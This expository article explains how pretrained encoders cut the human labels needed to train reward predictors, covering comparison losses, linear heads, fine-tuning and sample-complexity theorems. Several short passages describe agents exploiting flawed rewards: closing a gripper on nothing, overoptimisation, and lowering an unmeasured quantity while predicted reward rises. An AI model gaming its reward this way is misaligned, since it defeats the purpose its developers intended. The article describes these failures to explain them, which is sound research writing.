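# How Pretrained Representations Reduce the Labels Needed to Predict Reward

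## Learning a reward from a few labelled episodes

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times, receives a number (the reward) for how well it did, and shifts its behaviour toward whatever earned more. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no such number. Nobody can write a formula for a well-cleaned table or a helpful answer, though most people recognise either when they see it. Developers therefore train a reward predictor, or reward model, to score episodes in a way that matches human judgments. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a robot's trial or a chatbot's response to a prompt. Developers now often build reward predictors on models already trained on large amounts of text, images or video, which can reduce the number of judgments needed, sometimes to a handful.

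If an expert takes a minute to judge an episode and the agent trains on 100,000 episodes, judging them all takes about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. In an afternoon, the expert can label 100 to 200 episodes, and the reward predictor has to score the rest.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace this setting to 2016, when Paul Christiano introduced "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" and Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed it. The agent gets feedback on only some of its episodes but is judged on its behaviour in all of them. Learning from the labelled episodes alone is possible but very slow. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an early formal version, in which the reward is available in a small set of situations and the agent must use its unlabelled experience to succeed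 in a larger set.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a working system that runs three processes in parallel. The agent acts and learns to maximise the predicted reward. Software selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person says which clip is better. The predictor trains on all the comparisons collected so far. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The robotics rewards were simple, mostly linear functions of distances, positions and velocities, while the Atari predictors worked from four screen frames at a time. The games were also harder to learn, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the results fit the idea that the number of labels needed depends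 on how directly the input represents what the person cares about.

The term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" has since become rarer, but as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, any method with a separate reward model is in effect semi-supervised, because labelled episodes train the reward model and unlabelled ones train the agent. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) calls the problem "reinforcement learning from limited feedback" and studies which states to label under a fixed budget.

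### Scores and comparisons

A label can be a score or a comparison. For a score, the expert gives one episode a number, or just marks it a success or a failure. The predictor learns by regression, reducing the squared difference between its output and the expert's number. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for language models in which each response has several scores, such as coherence, correctness and verbosity. For a comparison, the expert says which of two episodes is better.

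Scores carry more information per episode than comparisons. Scoring twenty episodes orders all 190 pairs among them, ties aside, whereas twenty comparisons order only twenty pairs. But people find it hard to score consistently. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because their raters gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both kinds of label with a program that reported the true reward exactly in place of the rater. Comparisons still worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because rewards varied so much in size that regression was difficult. On Atari, where they clipped rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither kind was consistently better. Since the program's scores were always consistent, these results don't show how much inconsistent human scoring hurts learning.

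Learning from comparisons requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the predictor gives episodes A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Training minimises the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the person's choice, which is $\log(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$ for each pair.

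For example, an expert compares two trials of a robot that should put a cup on a shelf. In A the cup ends up on the shelf, in B it lies on its side on the table, and the expert prefers A. Early in training, the predictor scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, which gives the expert's choice a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, and the size of the gradient on each score is one minus this probability, here 0.73. Once the two scores have swapped, the probability is 0.73, the loss is 0.31 and the gradient size is 0.27. When A's score is 3 higher than B's, the loss is only 0.05, and this pair has little further effect on training.

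Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their scores to a mean of zero before passing them to the agent. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability to $0.9P + 0.05$. This matters when labels are few, because a single mistake by the expert can add at most $\log 20$, or about 3, to the loss, however confident the predictor was.

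The same loss works for language models, where the reward model assigns a score to a prompt and a complete response together, as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) explains. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant that reads both responses at once and outputs the letter of the better one. This gives a probability for each pair but no score for an individual response.

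### What a pretrained model supplies

Pretraining means training a network on a large, general dataset with a task that needs no reward labels, such as predicting the next word of a text or matching pictures to their captions. To do the task well, the network has to learn to compute internal numbers that track what is in the text or picture. The encoder is the part of the network that turns an input $x$ into a list of these numbers, $\phi(x)$, called the representation or the features.

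The simplest way to get a reward from the encoder is a linear head, or probe. The encoder's weights stay frozen, and the reward is a weighted sum of its features, $r(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$. If the encoder outputs 768 numbers, the expert's labels have to determine 769 parameters, counting the bias $b$. When the labels are scores, a direct formula gives the best weights, so the head doesn't need long training.

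Fine-tuning uses the reward labels to update the encoder too. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which for a language model can mean billions of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer parameters. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable parameters, about 0.4% as many. Fine-tuning can learn a feature that the encoder lacked, but the extra trainable parameters can also fit chance patterns in the labelled set.

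A model that follows instructions can predict reward without any change to its weights. The prompt describes the task and includes a few labelled examples if there are any, and the model responds with its judgment. How well this in-context learning works depends heavily on the model. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 response pairs, He and colleagues got 48% from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 52% from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before any preference training, about the same as random guessing. On the harder RewardBench 2, where random guessing would get 25% on most questions, Malik and colleagues got 79.5% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by prompting alone.

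The remaining option is to use the negative distance between $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(g)$ as the reward, where $g$ is a picture of the finished task, or a sentence describing it if the encoder maps words and pictures into the same space. This requires no fitting, but features unrelated to the task, such as lighting, also affect the reward.

### Twenty episodes, with and without an encoder

Suppose a robot has to lift a block off a table, and an expert labels 20 trials, ten as successes and ten as failures. The last camera frame of each trial is a 64 by 64 colour image, which makes 12,288 numbers. A weighted sum of these numbers has 12,288 weights, but the labels give only 20 equations, so infinitely many choices of weights fit all 20 labels. Weights could also be found to fit labels assigned at random, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that the weights detect whether the block was lifted. If most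 of the failures happened in the morning and most of the successes in the afternoon, the brightness of a window in the frame would predict the labels about as well as the block does. The weights could then rely on the window, which covers far more pixels than the block.

Now suppose an encoder supplies one number, $h$, that is close to 1 when the block is off the table and close to 0 when it is not. The predictor becomes $r = ah + b$, with two unknowns. Suppose also that the block left the table in ten of twenty trials, and that the expert mislabels one trial in each group. The average label is 0.9 for the lifted blocks and 0.1 for the others, and each average is uncertain by about 0.095. The gap between them is 0.8, about six times its uncertainty of 0.13. Twenty labels are therefore plenty for the predictor to rank lifted above not lifted, and it will do so in the next 10,000 trials too,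 as long as $h$ still tracks whether the block is off the table.

In a real encoder, "lifted" will be a direction across several hundred features, and 20 labels are too few to determine several hundred weights. The method can still work if a few directions account for most of the variation between episodes and a penalty on large weights suppresses the other directions. Sample-complexity bounds make this condition precise.

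The example can fail in two ways that need different fixes. First, the gripper may have been closed whenever the block was up in all 20 trials. The labels then cannot distinguish a closed gripper from a raised block, and an agent can collect the reward by closing its gripper on nothing. Labelling a few trials where this happens fixes the problem. Second, the encoder may give the same features for a block on the table and a block one centimetre above it. No linear head can then tell them apart, however many labels it is trained on, so the encoder has to be changed.

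Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, tested small artificial environments where the reward was an exact weighted sum of eight features given to the learner. The learner could request labels for any of the 4,096 single steps in the dataset. Their method picks steps where the reward model is uncertain and from which the agent can reach promising states. In the environment with 48 states, 12 labels chosen this way were enough to train an agent to 95% of the return it would get with every step labelled. Random selection needed 132 labels, 11 times as many. In the environment with 32 states, their method needed 12 labels and random selection needed 36. In four further tasks, where the learner had to learn its features from data, the same method needed labels on 0.15% to 3.17% of the states, or very roughly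 500 to 6,000 labels. Those tasks are also harder in other respects, so having to learn the features does not explain the whole difference.

### Counting the labels

An older result seems to contradict the pixel example. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) trained reward predictors for a simulated robot arm on 64-by-64 camera images, with annotations on only 16 to 47 episodes per task. They used the predictors to score datasets of about 8,000 episodes, and agents trained on those scores performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

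The small episode counts leave out much of the data used. The annotations marked every time step, and an episode could last 400 steps, so even 16 episodes can contain thousands of labels, though many are near-duplicates because neighbouring frames look alike. Training also used several thousand unlabelled episodes, each provisionally counted as a failure. Without them results were erratic, and even eight times as much annotation seldom made up for their absence. Finally, Konyushkova and colleagues annotated another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose among candidate predictors. For the object-insertion task, they used 16 annotated episodes for training and 101 for choosing a predictor.

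A claim about "few labels" needs to distinguish target labels, upstream labels and unlabelled data. Target labels are human judgments about the task whose reward the predictor is learning, including those used to choose a model. Upstream labels are human judgments used for the pretrained model or for other tasks before the first target label was collected. Unlabelled data are episodes that nobody judged, even if the predictor's own guesses about them, known as pseudo-labels, prove useful.

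He and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 43,750 human-labelled comparisons, a sixteenth of their dataset, and it scored 68.8% on RewardBench. They then used the model to label the remaining pairs, kept the labels with at least 80% confidence, and retrained it. After three rounds it scored 84.2%, compared with 86.2% for a model trained on all the human labels. Label counts can be misleading, however. The paper lists zero labelled examples for a smaller model, PairRM, which improved from 58.0% to 70.1%. But PairRM was already a reward model, so the zero counts only target labels and leaves out the human judgments used in its earlier training.

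Language models that follow instructions raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. After pretraining, developers post-train such a model with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, then usually with further stages that use preferences between answers. Ahrabian and colleagues trained several versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same small set of reward labels. The reward model built from the raw pretrained version scored 72.9 on RewardBench, compared with 83.2 for Meta's instruction-tuned version and 84.2 for a version from the open Tulu 3 project that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. Scores on ordinary chat questions hardly changed. Most of the gain came on safety questions (64.7 to 84.9) and deliberately tricky chat questions (53.7 to 70.8), where post-training data is likely to contain similar material.

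That is a gain of 11 points with no change in the target labels. Upstream judgments shouldn't get all the credit, because post-training also teaches skills and formats. More upstream judgments also don't always raise the score. Tulu's next stage, which trains on preferences, lowered it to 81.6, and the finished model scored 80.2. Ahrabian and colleagues had few models to test and leave the cause open. Malik and colleagues also found that the starting model matters. On mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model beat those built on Llama models ten times the size.

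The choice of data can also depend on upstream judgments that are easy to miss. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes robot reward models that need no manual reward labels. They learn from the order of video frames, on the assumption that later frames show more progress, with each episode's timeline running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This assumption is reasonable only for episodes that went well, so the method uses successful attempts and demonstrations, which means somebody had to perform the task properly or sort the successes from the failures.

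### Measuring a reward predictor

The simplest measure is pair accuracy, which is how often the predictor gives the higher score to the episode known to be better, over pairs it has not seen. Guessing gives 50%. Malik and colleagues use one good response and three bad ones for most of their questions, which lowers the guessing rate to 25% and leaves more room for strong models to differ. Accuracy doesn't measure margins, so a predictor that scores the better option slightly higher gets the same result as one that scores it much higher.

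A second measure is the best-of-N gain. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward predictor picks the one it scores highest. The gain is the true quality of the picks minus the average quality of a single draw. Malik and colleagues used best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt. The results correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.87, so accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among existing responses.

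Picking the best of N also moves the output away from what the language model would normally write. This shift is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})$ over the new outputs. A response that the predictor scores above a fraction $u$ of the model's usual outputs becomes $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the new outputs gives $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or slightly less if there are ties. For 16 responses this is 1.84, so best-of-16 applies only mild optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning can shift the output much further, and developers commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the predicted reward to limit the shift. With enough optimisation, the predicted reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is known as overoptimisation.

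The third measure is the trained agent's return, which is the total true reward it earns after learning from the predicted reward. This is what people ultimately want to know, but it is the hardest measure to interpret because it tests the predictor and the learning algorithm together. Konyushkova and colleagues gave the same kind of learned reward to two algorithms. One produced good agents on all four tasks. The other failed completely, although it had scored reasonably on two of the tasks with the true reward. Malik and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with middling accuracy led to about the same final quality as those with good accuracy. Some of the most accurate ones hardly helped, because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained.

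A high return doesn't prove that the reward predictor is accurate. With 1,400 comparisons, some of Christiano and colleagues' agents did slightly better than agents given the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success. A predictor can also fail on behaviour that the agent had not yet shown when the labels were collected. When the researchers collected all the comparisons for Pong at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

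Different kinds of study address different parts of the problem. A theorem gives a label count for every task that meets its assumptions, but doesn't establish whether a given encoder meets them. Training a frozen and a fine-tuned predictor on the same labels isolates the effect of fine-tuning for that encoder and dataset. Experiments with prompts or with no target labels show how much the base model already supplies, but seldom whose judgments that reflects. Scaling studies can vary model size and label count widely, usually because a large reward model replaces the human labellers, which leaves out human error. Simulated control experiments also leave out human error when a program supplies the preferences, though researchers can check the results against the true return. Experiments on physical robots include real cameras and real clutter, but so few trials that chance can affect the results.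 An audit can find a consistent slant in a finished reward model without establishing whether it came from the labels or the base model. To separate the two, researchers can repeat the pretraining with a different random seed and keep the labels the same, but this takes so much compute that they mostly do it with small models.

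## Theory: why a good representation reduces the labels needed

In the block-lifting example, 20 labels were enough because the encoder supplied a single useful number. When the labels are scores, a short calculation gives the number of extra labels needed for each additional feature.

### The d/n result

Suppose the expert's score for episode $x$ is $y = w^* \cdot \phi(x) + e$. The encoder supplies $d$ fixed features $\phi(x)$, and the true weights $w^*$ are unknown. The random noise $e$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$, and represents the expert's inconsistency. Least squares finds the weights $\hat w$ that minimize the total squared error on $n$ labelled episodes.

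Let $\Phi$ be the table of features, with one row per labelled episode, and let $\mathbf e$ be the list of the $n$ noise values. Substituting the scores into the least-squares formula gives

$$\Phi \hat w - \Phi w^* = \Phi(\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top \mathbf e.$$

The matrix in front of $\mathbf e$ is a projection. It keeps the part of the noise that some weighting of the features could reproduce, and removes the rest. The noise has $n$ independent directions, each with variance $s^2$, and the projection keeps $d$ of them. The squared errors over the labelled episodes therefore add up to $s^2 d$ on average, and the error per episode is

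$$\text{excess error} = \frac{s^2 d}{n}.$$

This is the mean squared gap between the predicted reward and the reward that the true weights would give. The gap is larger on new episodes, $s^2 d/(n-d-1)$ if the features are normally distributed, but the difference is small when $n$ is much larger than $d$.

Suppose the expert scores episodes out of 10, and repeated scores for the same episode have a standard deviation of 1 point, so $s^2 = 1$. With 10 features and 200 labels, the excess error is 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 points. The same accuracy with 768 features would take 15,360 labels, or 256 hours at a minute each. With the 12,288 raw numbers of a small camera image, it would take 245,760 labels and 4,096 hours, which is more than two working years. An encoder that reduced the image to the right 10 features would bring this down to 200 labels, or about 3 hours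 and 20 minutes.

### Effective dimension

Real encoders output hundreds or thousands of features, so the $d/n$ result alone would suggest that 200 labels are hopeless. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the average squared error, can still succeed if the features vary mostly along a few directions. Along a direction in which the features have variance $v_i$, the penalised fit keeps a fraction $v_i/(v_i+\lambda)$ of the weight that ordinary least squares would assign. The effective dimension is the sum of these fractions:

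$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{v_i}{v_i + \lambda}.$$

The error due to noise is then at most about $s^2 d_{\text{eff}}/n$, whatever the number of coordinates.

For example, let the variance along direction $i$ be $1/i^2$ and let $\lambda = 0.01$. The fit keeps 99% of the weight along the first direction, 50% along the tenth and 1% along the hundredth. The effective dimension is 15.1 with 1,000 features and 15.2 with 4,000. With 200 labels and $s^2 = 1$, the noise adds an error of at most about 0.08.

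The penalty also introduces error by shrinking weights that the predictor needs. Suppose the reward depends only on the hundredth direction, which typically changes scores by 1 point. The fit recovers 1% of that effect, leaving a squared error of 0.98. Reducing the penalty to 0.0001 recovers half the effect, but with 1,000 features it also raises the effective dimension to about 147. Even when the encoder records the right information, a long list of features therefore needs few labels only if the reward depends mostly on directions in which the features vary a lot.

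### Learning the representation on earlier tasks

The $d/n$ result takes the features as given, although somebody had to spend data on learning them. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, worked out what this costs in a two-stage procedure. The first stage trains one shared representation on $T$ earlier tasks, with a separate head for each, using $N$ labelled examples in total. The second stage freezes the representation and trains a head for the new task on $n$ target labels. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess error on the new task is at most

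$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{rep}} + T\,C_{\text{head}}}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{head}}}{n}}.$$

$C_{\text{rep}}$ and $C_{\text{head}}$ measure how complex the representation and the heads are allowed to be, which for simple models is roughly their number of parameters. $C_{\text{rep}}$ appears only in the first term, which shrinks as the number of upstream examples grows. If the new task were learned from scratch, the second term would contain $C_{\text{rep}} + C_{\text{head}}$ instead.

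The number $\nu$ measures the diversity of the earlier tasks. The tasks have diversity $\nu$ if, for any representation, the loss its flaws add on the new task it suits least is at most $1/\nu$ times the average loss they add on the earlier tasks, plus a small constant. With linear heads, $\nu$ depends on how well the weight vectors of the earlier tasks cover all directions. Suppose there are two features and 100 earlier tasks that each depend on just one of them. If 50 tasks depend on each feature, the smallest eigenvalue, which measures this coverage, is 0.5. If 99 depend on the first and one on the second, it is 0.01, and the same guarantee takes 2,500 times as much upstream data. If no task depends on the second feature, there is no guarantee.

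The theorem also assumes that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution, that the learner can express the true representation and heads, and that training finds the best fit. The last assumption is optimistic for neural networks. When Tripuraneni and colleagues apply the theorem to success-or-failure labels with a linear representation, the target term becomes $\sqrt{d/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{D/n}$ for learning from $D$ raw inputs. With 12,288 pixel values and 10 shared features, reaching the same bound takes about 1,200 times fewer target labels, once upstream data are plentiful.

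Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, obtained a sharper result for scores, squared loss and linear representations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess error is at most a constant times

$$s^2\left(\frac{d D \log(\kappa N/T)}{c N} + \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The second term is the same $d/n$ result, but for features that the learner had to find. In the first term, $c$ measures how well the upstream inputs cover the variation in the target inputs, and $\kappa$ compares the largest and smallest variances. Ignoring the logarithms and setting $c = 1$, the two terms are equal when $N = Dn$, which is about 2.5 million upstream examples for the camera image and 200 target labels. The proof also assumes at least twice as many earlier tasks as shared features, and many more than $D$ examples for each task.

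Du and colleagues also analyze representations with no fixed limit on the number of features. Without a learned representation, their bound on the target error grows with the square root of the inputs' total variance. Learning a representation replaces the total with the largest variance in any single direction. If 1,000 input coordinates vary equally and independently, the total is 1,000 times the largest. As with effective dimension, the benefit depends more on the structure of the data than on the number of coordinates. It also requires the earlier tasks' weights to lie close to a small number of common directions.

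These theorems concern many labelled tasks, but a language model typically pretrains on only one, predicting words. *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (Zhao, Chen and Du, 2023) treats the possible answers as the tasks. A model that fills in masked words chooses among about 30,000 word pieces, far more than the 768 to 2,048 features in a typical representation. The smallest singular value of the model's last layer measures how well the word pieces cover those features, and a larger value gives a better guarantee on the new task. The guarantee still requires that the same representation be optimal for both predicting words and the new task, which may not hold when the new task is predicting reward.

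An experiment with images supports the idea that diversity matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*, pretrained image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then trained linear heads on the frozen features for six other tasks. Adding classes or adding pictures per class improved results on those tasks. When the total number of pictures was fixed, a balance between the two worked best.

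### Why predicting text can produce useful features

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, argued that these probabilities often contain the answer to a classification task. For example, we can classify a film review by adding "This movie is" to the end and checking whether "good" or "boring" is more likely to come next. A linear head can make this comparison because it is a weighted sum of word probabilities. A linear head could predict reward in the same way if people tend to write different words after good answers than after bad ones.

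They call a task "natural" if a linear head on the true next-word probabilities, with no weight larger than $B$, can reach a low loss $\tau$. Suppose a language model's own prediction loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Then some linear head on its word probabilities has a loss of at most

$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

$\gamma$ reflects how common texts like the task's are in the pretraining data. With $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second term is 0.14 if the task and pretraining texts are identical in kind ($\gamma = 1$). If the task's texts make up a thousandth of the pretraining data, the term is 4.5, which is too large to be useful because a head that always outputs zero has a logistic loss of 0.69. The term is this large because it covers the worst case, in which all of the model's errors fall on the task's texts. More evenly spread errors would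 give a tighter bound.

In their experiments with a small GPT-2 model, a linear head on the 768 frozen internal features classified the sentiment of film-review sentences with 87.5% accuracy, compared with 91.4% after fine-tuning. A head that used the probabilities of at most 30 relevant words reached 82.6%. These results fit the idea that the word probabilities already contain the answer, but the heads trained on about 6,900 labelled sentences, so the experiments did not test learning from only a few labels. The main theorem for models like GPT-2 covers features computed from the predicted word probabilities, which gave 83.3%. People normally use the internal features, which did better, but the linear relation that would extend the theorem to them held only weakly.

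In *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, Wei, Xie and Ma (2021) studied when word probabilities reveal a hidden property of a text. They assumed that the text comes from a hidden Markov model, which moves through a sequence of hidden states that each produce words with fixed probabilities. Suppose a writer uses "great" with probability 0.6 when approving of something and 0.1 when disapproving. If the probability of approval given the rest of the text is $q$, a perfect language model gives "great" probability $P = 0.1 + 0.5q$. A linear head can therefore recover $q$ as $(P - 0.1)/0.5$. If approving and disapproving writers were equally likely to use each word, no head could recover $q$.

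In general, a linear head works if no hidden state's word probabilities are a weighted sum of the other states' probabilities. That requires at least as many words as hidden states, but Wei and colleagues expect real language to have more states than words. Prompt tuning trains an extra input vector along with the head, and requires the word probabilities to be linearly independent only for the states that matter to the task. It also requires a technical condition on how the text moves between states. On synthetic text that violated the stronger condition, prompt tuning did well and training the head alone did poorly.

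Both analyses prove that a good head exists, but neither gives the number of labels needed to find it. That number still depends on the head's size or effective dimension.

### Fine-tuning and intrinsic dimension

Fine-tuning can succeed with a few thousand labels even though it adjusts hundreds of millions of weights, which seems to contradict the $d/n$ result. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, proposed that the necessary weight changes lie in a much smaller space. They drew a random set of $d$ directions in the space of all weights and trained only the distance to move along each. They measured intrinsic dimension as the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of full fine-tuning's performance.

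RoBERTa-Large, a language model released in 2019, had an intrinsic dimension of 207 for recognising paraphrases and 774 for recognising duplicate questions. For the smaller and older BERT-Base, the figures were 1,608 and 8,030. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks during pretraining. The intrinsic dimension kept falling as pretraining went on, even though pretraining didn't include those tasks. Among existing models, larger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

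"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" proved that the error on new examples exceeds the training error by at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of directions trained and $n$ is the number of labeled examples. By this bound, RoBERTa-Large would need about an eighth as many paraphrase labels as BERT-Base. But the proof covers only training restricted to the random directions, and nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a small space. RoBERTa-Large's 207 directions were also measured using all of the roughly 3,700 training examples, so 207 isn't the number of labels it needs. The threshold, 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy, is lenient too. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy on a yes-or-no task, the threshold is 76.5%, which gives up about a quarter of the gain over guessing.

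Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, pointed out that older bounds, such as that of Du and colleagues, do not explain why larger pretrained models seem to need fewer target labels in practice. In those bounds, more pretraining data shrink the upstream term but do not change the rate at which target labels reduce the error.

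Their explanation uses a structure they call caulking, after the filling of gaps with sealant. They split a pretrained model into a feature extractor and a final part, and insert a small trainable adapter between them. The target function is "caulkable" if some adapter from a given class makes the combined model match it closely enough. Suppose that $J$ adjustable parameters can approximate any adapter in the class to within about $J^{-\beta}$, so that a larger $\beta$ means simpler adapters. Suppose also that the final part is smooth, with an exponent $\alpha$ that is at most 1. The squared error then has one part of about $J^{-2\alpha\beta}$ from the approximation and another of about $J/n$ from noise in the labels. Choosing $J$ to balance the two gives, up to logarithms,

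$$\text{error} \lesssim n^{-\frac{2\alpha\beta}{2\alpha\beta+1}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the error falls as $n^{-2/3}$, and reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 labels if the constants are 1. If better pretraining leaves a gap that simpler adapters can fill, with $\beta = 4$, the error falls as $n^{-8/9}$ and about 180 labels are enough. Fukuchi and colleagues proved that target labels become more effective in this way if the required adapters become simpler as the pretraining data grow. They give no pretraining method that guarantees simpler adapters, and their theorem does not directly cover LoRA, which changes many layers at once.

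Their experiments are consistent with the theory but small. On clip-art pictures, an image model with 68 million parameters did best with a one-layer adapter, while a similar model with 26 million parameters needed a deeper one. They found a similar pattern when they connected image encoders of two sizes to a small language model. These experiments varied model size, while the theorem is about the amount of pretraining data.

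### Learning from comparisons

Reward models for language mostly learn from comparisons instead of scores. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed that a similar result holds. They assume fixed features, a reward that is exactly linear in them, and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Apart from a term for regularisation, the typical error in the predicted reward difference, over the pairs that people compared, is at most a constant times

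$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Squaring it gives $d/n$ again, with an extra factor $1/\gamma^2$. This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the one in the language-model bound. It is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of rewards the model allows, $1/(2 + e^M + e^{-M})$, where $M$ is the largest possible reward. At $M = 1$ the extra factor is 26, and at $M = 5$ it is about 22,600.

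The factor is so large because choices between very unequal options carry little information. If the true difference is 3, people pick the better option 95% of the time, and a few more such choices hardly help distinguish a difference of 3 from one of 4. The information in one comparison is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 for a difference of 3. When most pairs are close, the standard large-sample approximation gives a squared error of about $4d/n$, much better than the worst case. With $d = 10$ features and $n = 200$ comparisons, the squared error is about 0.2 and the typical error about 0.45, on a scale where a difference of 1 means a 73% preference.

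The result extends to whole episodes if people compare them by total reward. The features of each step then add up, so learning from 400-step episodes involves no more weights than learning from single steps. The assumption fails when, for example, a person judges a robot's trial by its last frame.

An agent can behave badly even when the reward model predicts differences well on the labelled pairs. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible actions in which always taking the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner collects. When few comparisons include an action, its fitted reward can be too high by chance, and the agent then picks that action. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each fitted reward fixes the problem, and the loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of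 comparisons. A KL penalty on the agent has a similar effect, because it discourages behaviour that the labels did not cover.

### When the encoder omits something

All the bounds above assume that the features contain everything, or nearly everything, the reward depends on. Suppose instead that the true reward is $a + 0.5u$, where $a$ is a weighted sum of the encoder's 10 features and $u$ is something the encoder omits, such as how hard the gripper squeezes the block. Let $a$ and $u$ be independent, each with variance 1.

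The best predictor the features allow is $a$, and its squared error is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The effect of $u$ also adds noise to the training scores, so with $s^2 = 1$ the total error is about $0.25 + 1.25 \times 10/n$. If the encoder included $u$ as an eleventh feature, the error would be $11/n$.

| Labels | Error if the encoder omits $u$ | Error if the encoder includes $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.375 | 0.110 |
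| 1,000 | 0.263 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.250 | 0.0001 |

More labels cannot reduce the error below 0.25. If $a$ and $u$ follow normal distributions, this floor also limits pair accuracy to 85%, even if the expert is perfectly consistent.

A floor like this can do little harm at first. Picking the best of 16 episodes by $a$ alone gains 1.77 points of true reward, compared with 1.97 when picking by the true reward itself. But this calculation assumes that $u$ stays independent of $a$. If an agent can raise $a$ by squeezing the block harder, and squeezing lowers the true reward, further training on the predicted reward steadily lowers $u$, and the predictor's output does not reflect the decline.

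Upstream training can cause such an omission. Tripuraneni and colleagues explain that if none of the earlier tasks depends on some component of the true representation, training provides no way to distinguish that component from a spurious one, and a new task that needs it will not benefit from transfer. Fine-tuning the encoder can remove the floor by learning $u$, but with few labels it can also distort features that were already good.

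### When two features fit the labels equally well

The opposite problem arises when the encoder has the right feature along with another that fits just as well. In the 20 trials described earlier, ten of them successes, the gripper was closed exactly when the block was up. Suppose the encoder has one feature for each fact. The block feature is 1 when the block is up, the gripper feature is 3 when the gripper is closed, and each is 0 otherwise. The gripper feature may be larger because closed grippers made more of a difference in the pretraining data.

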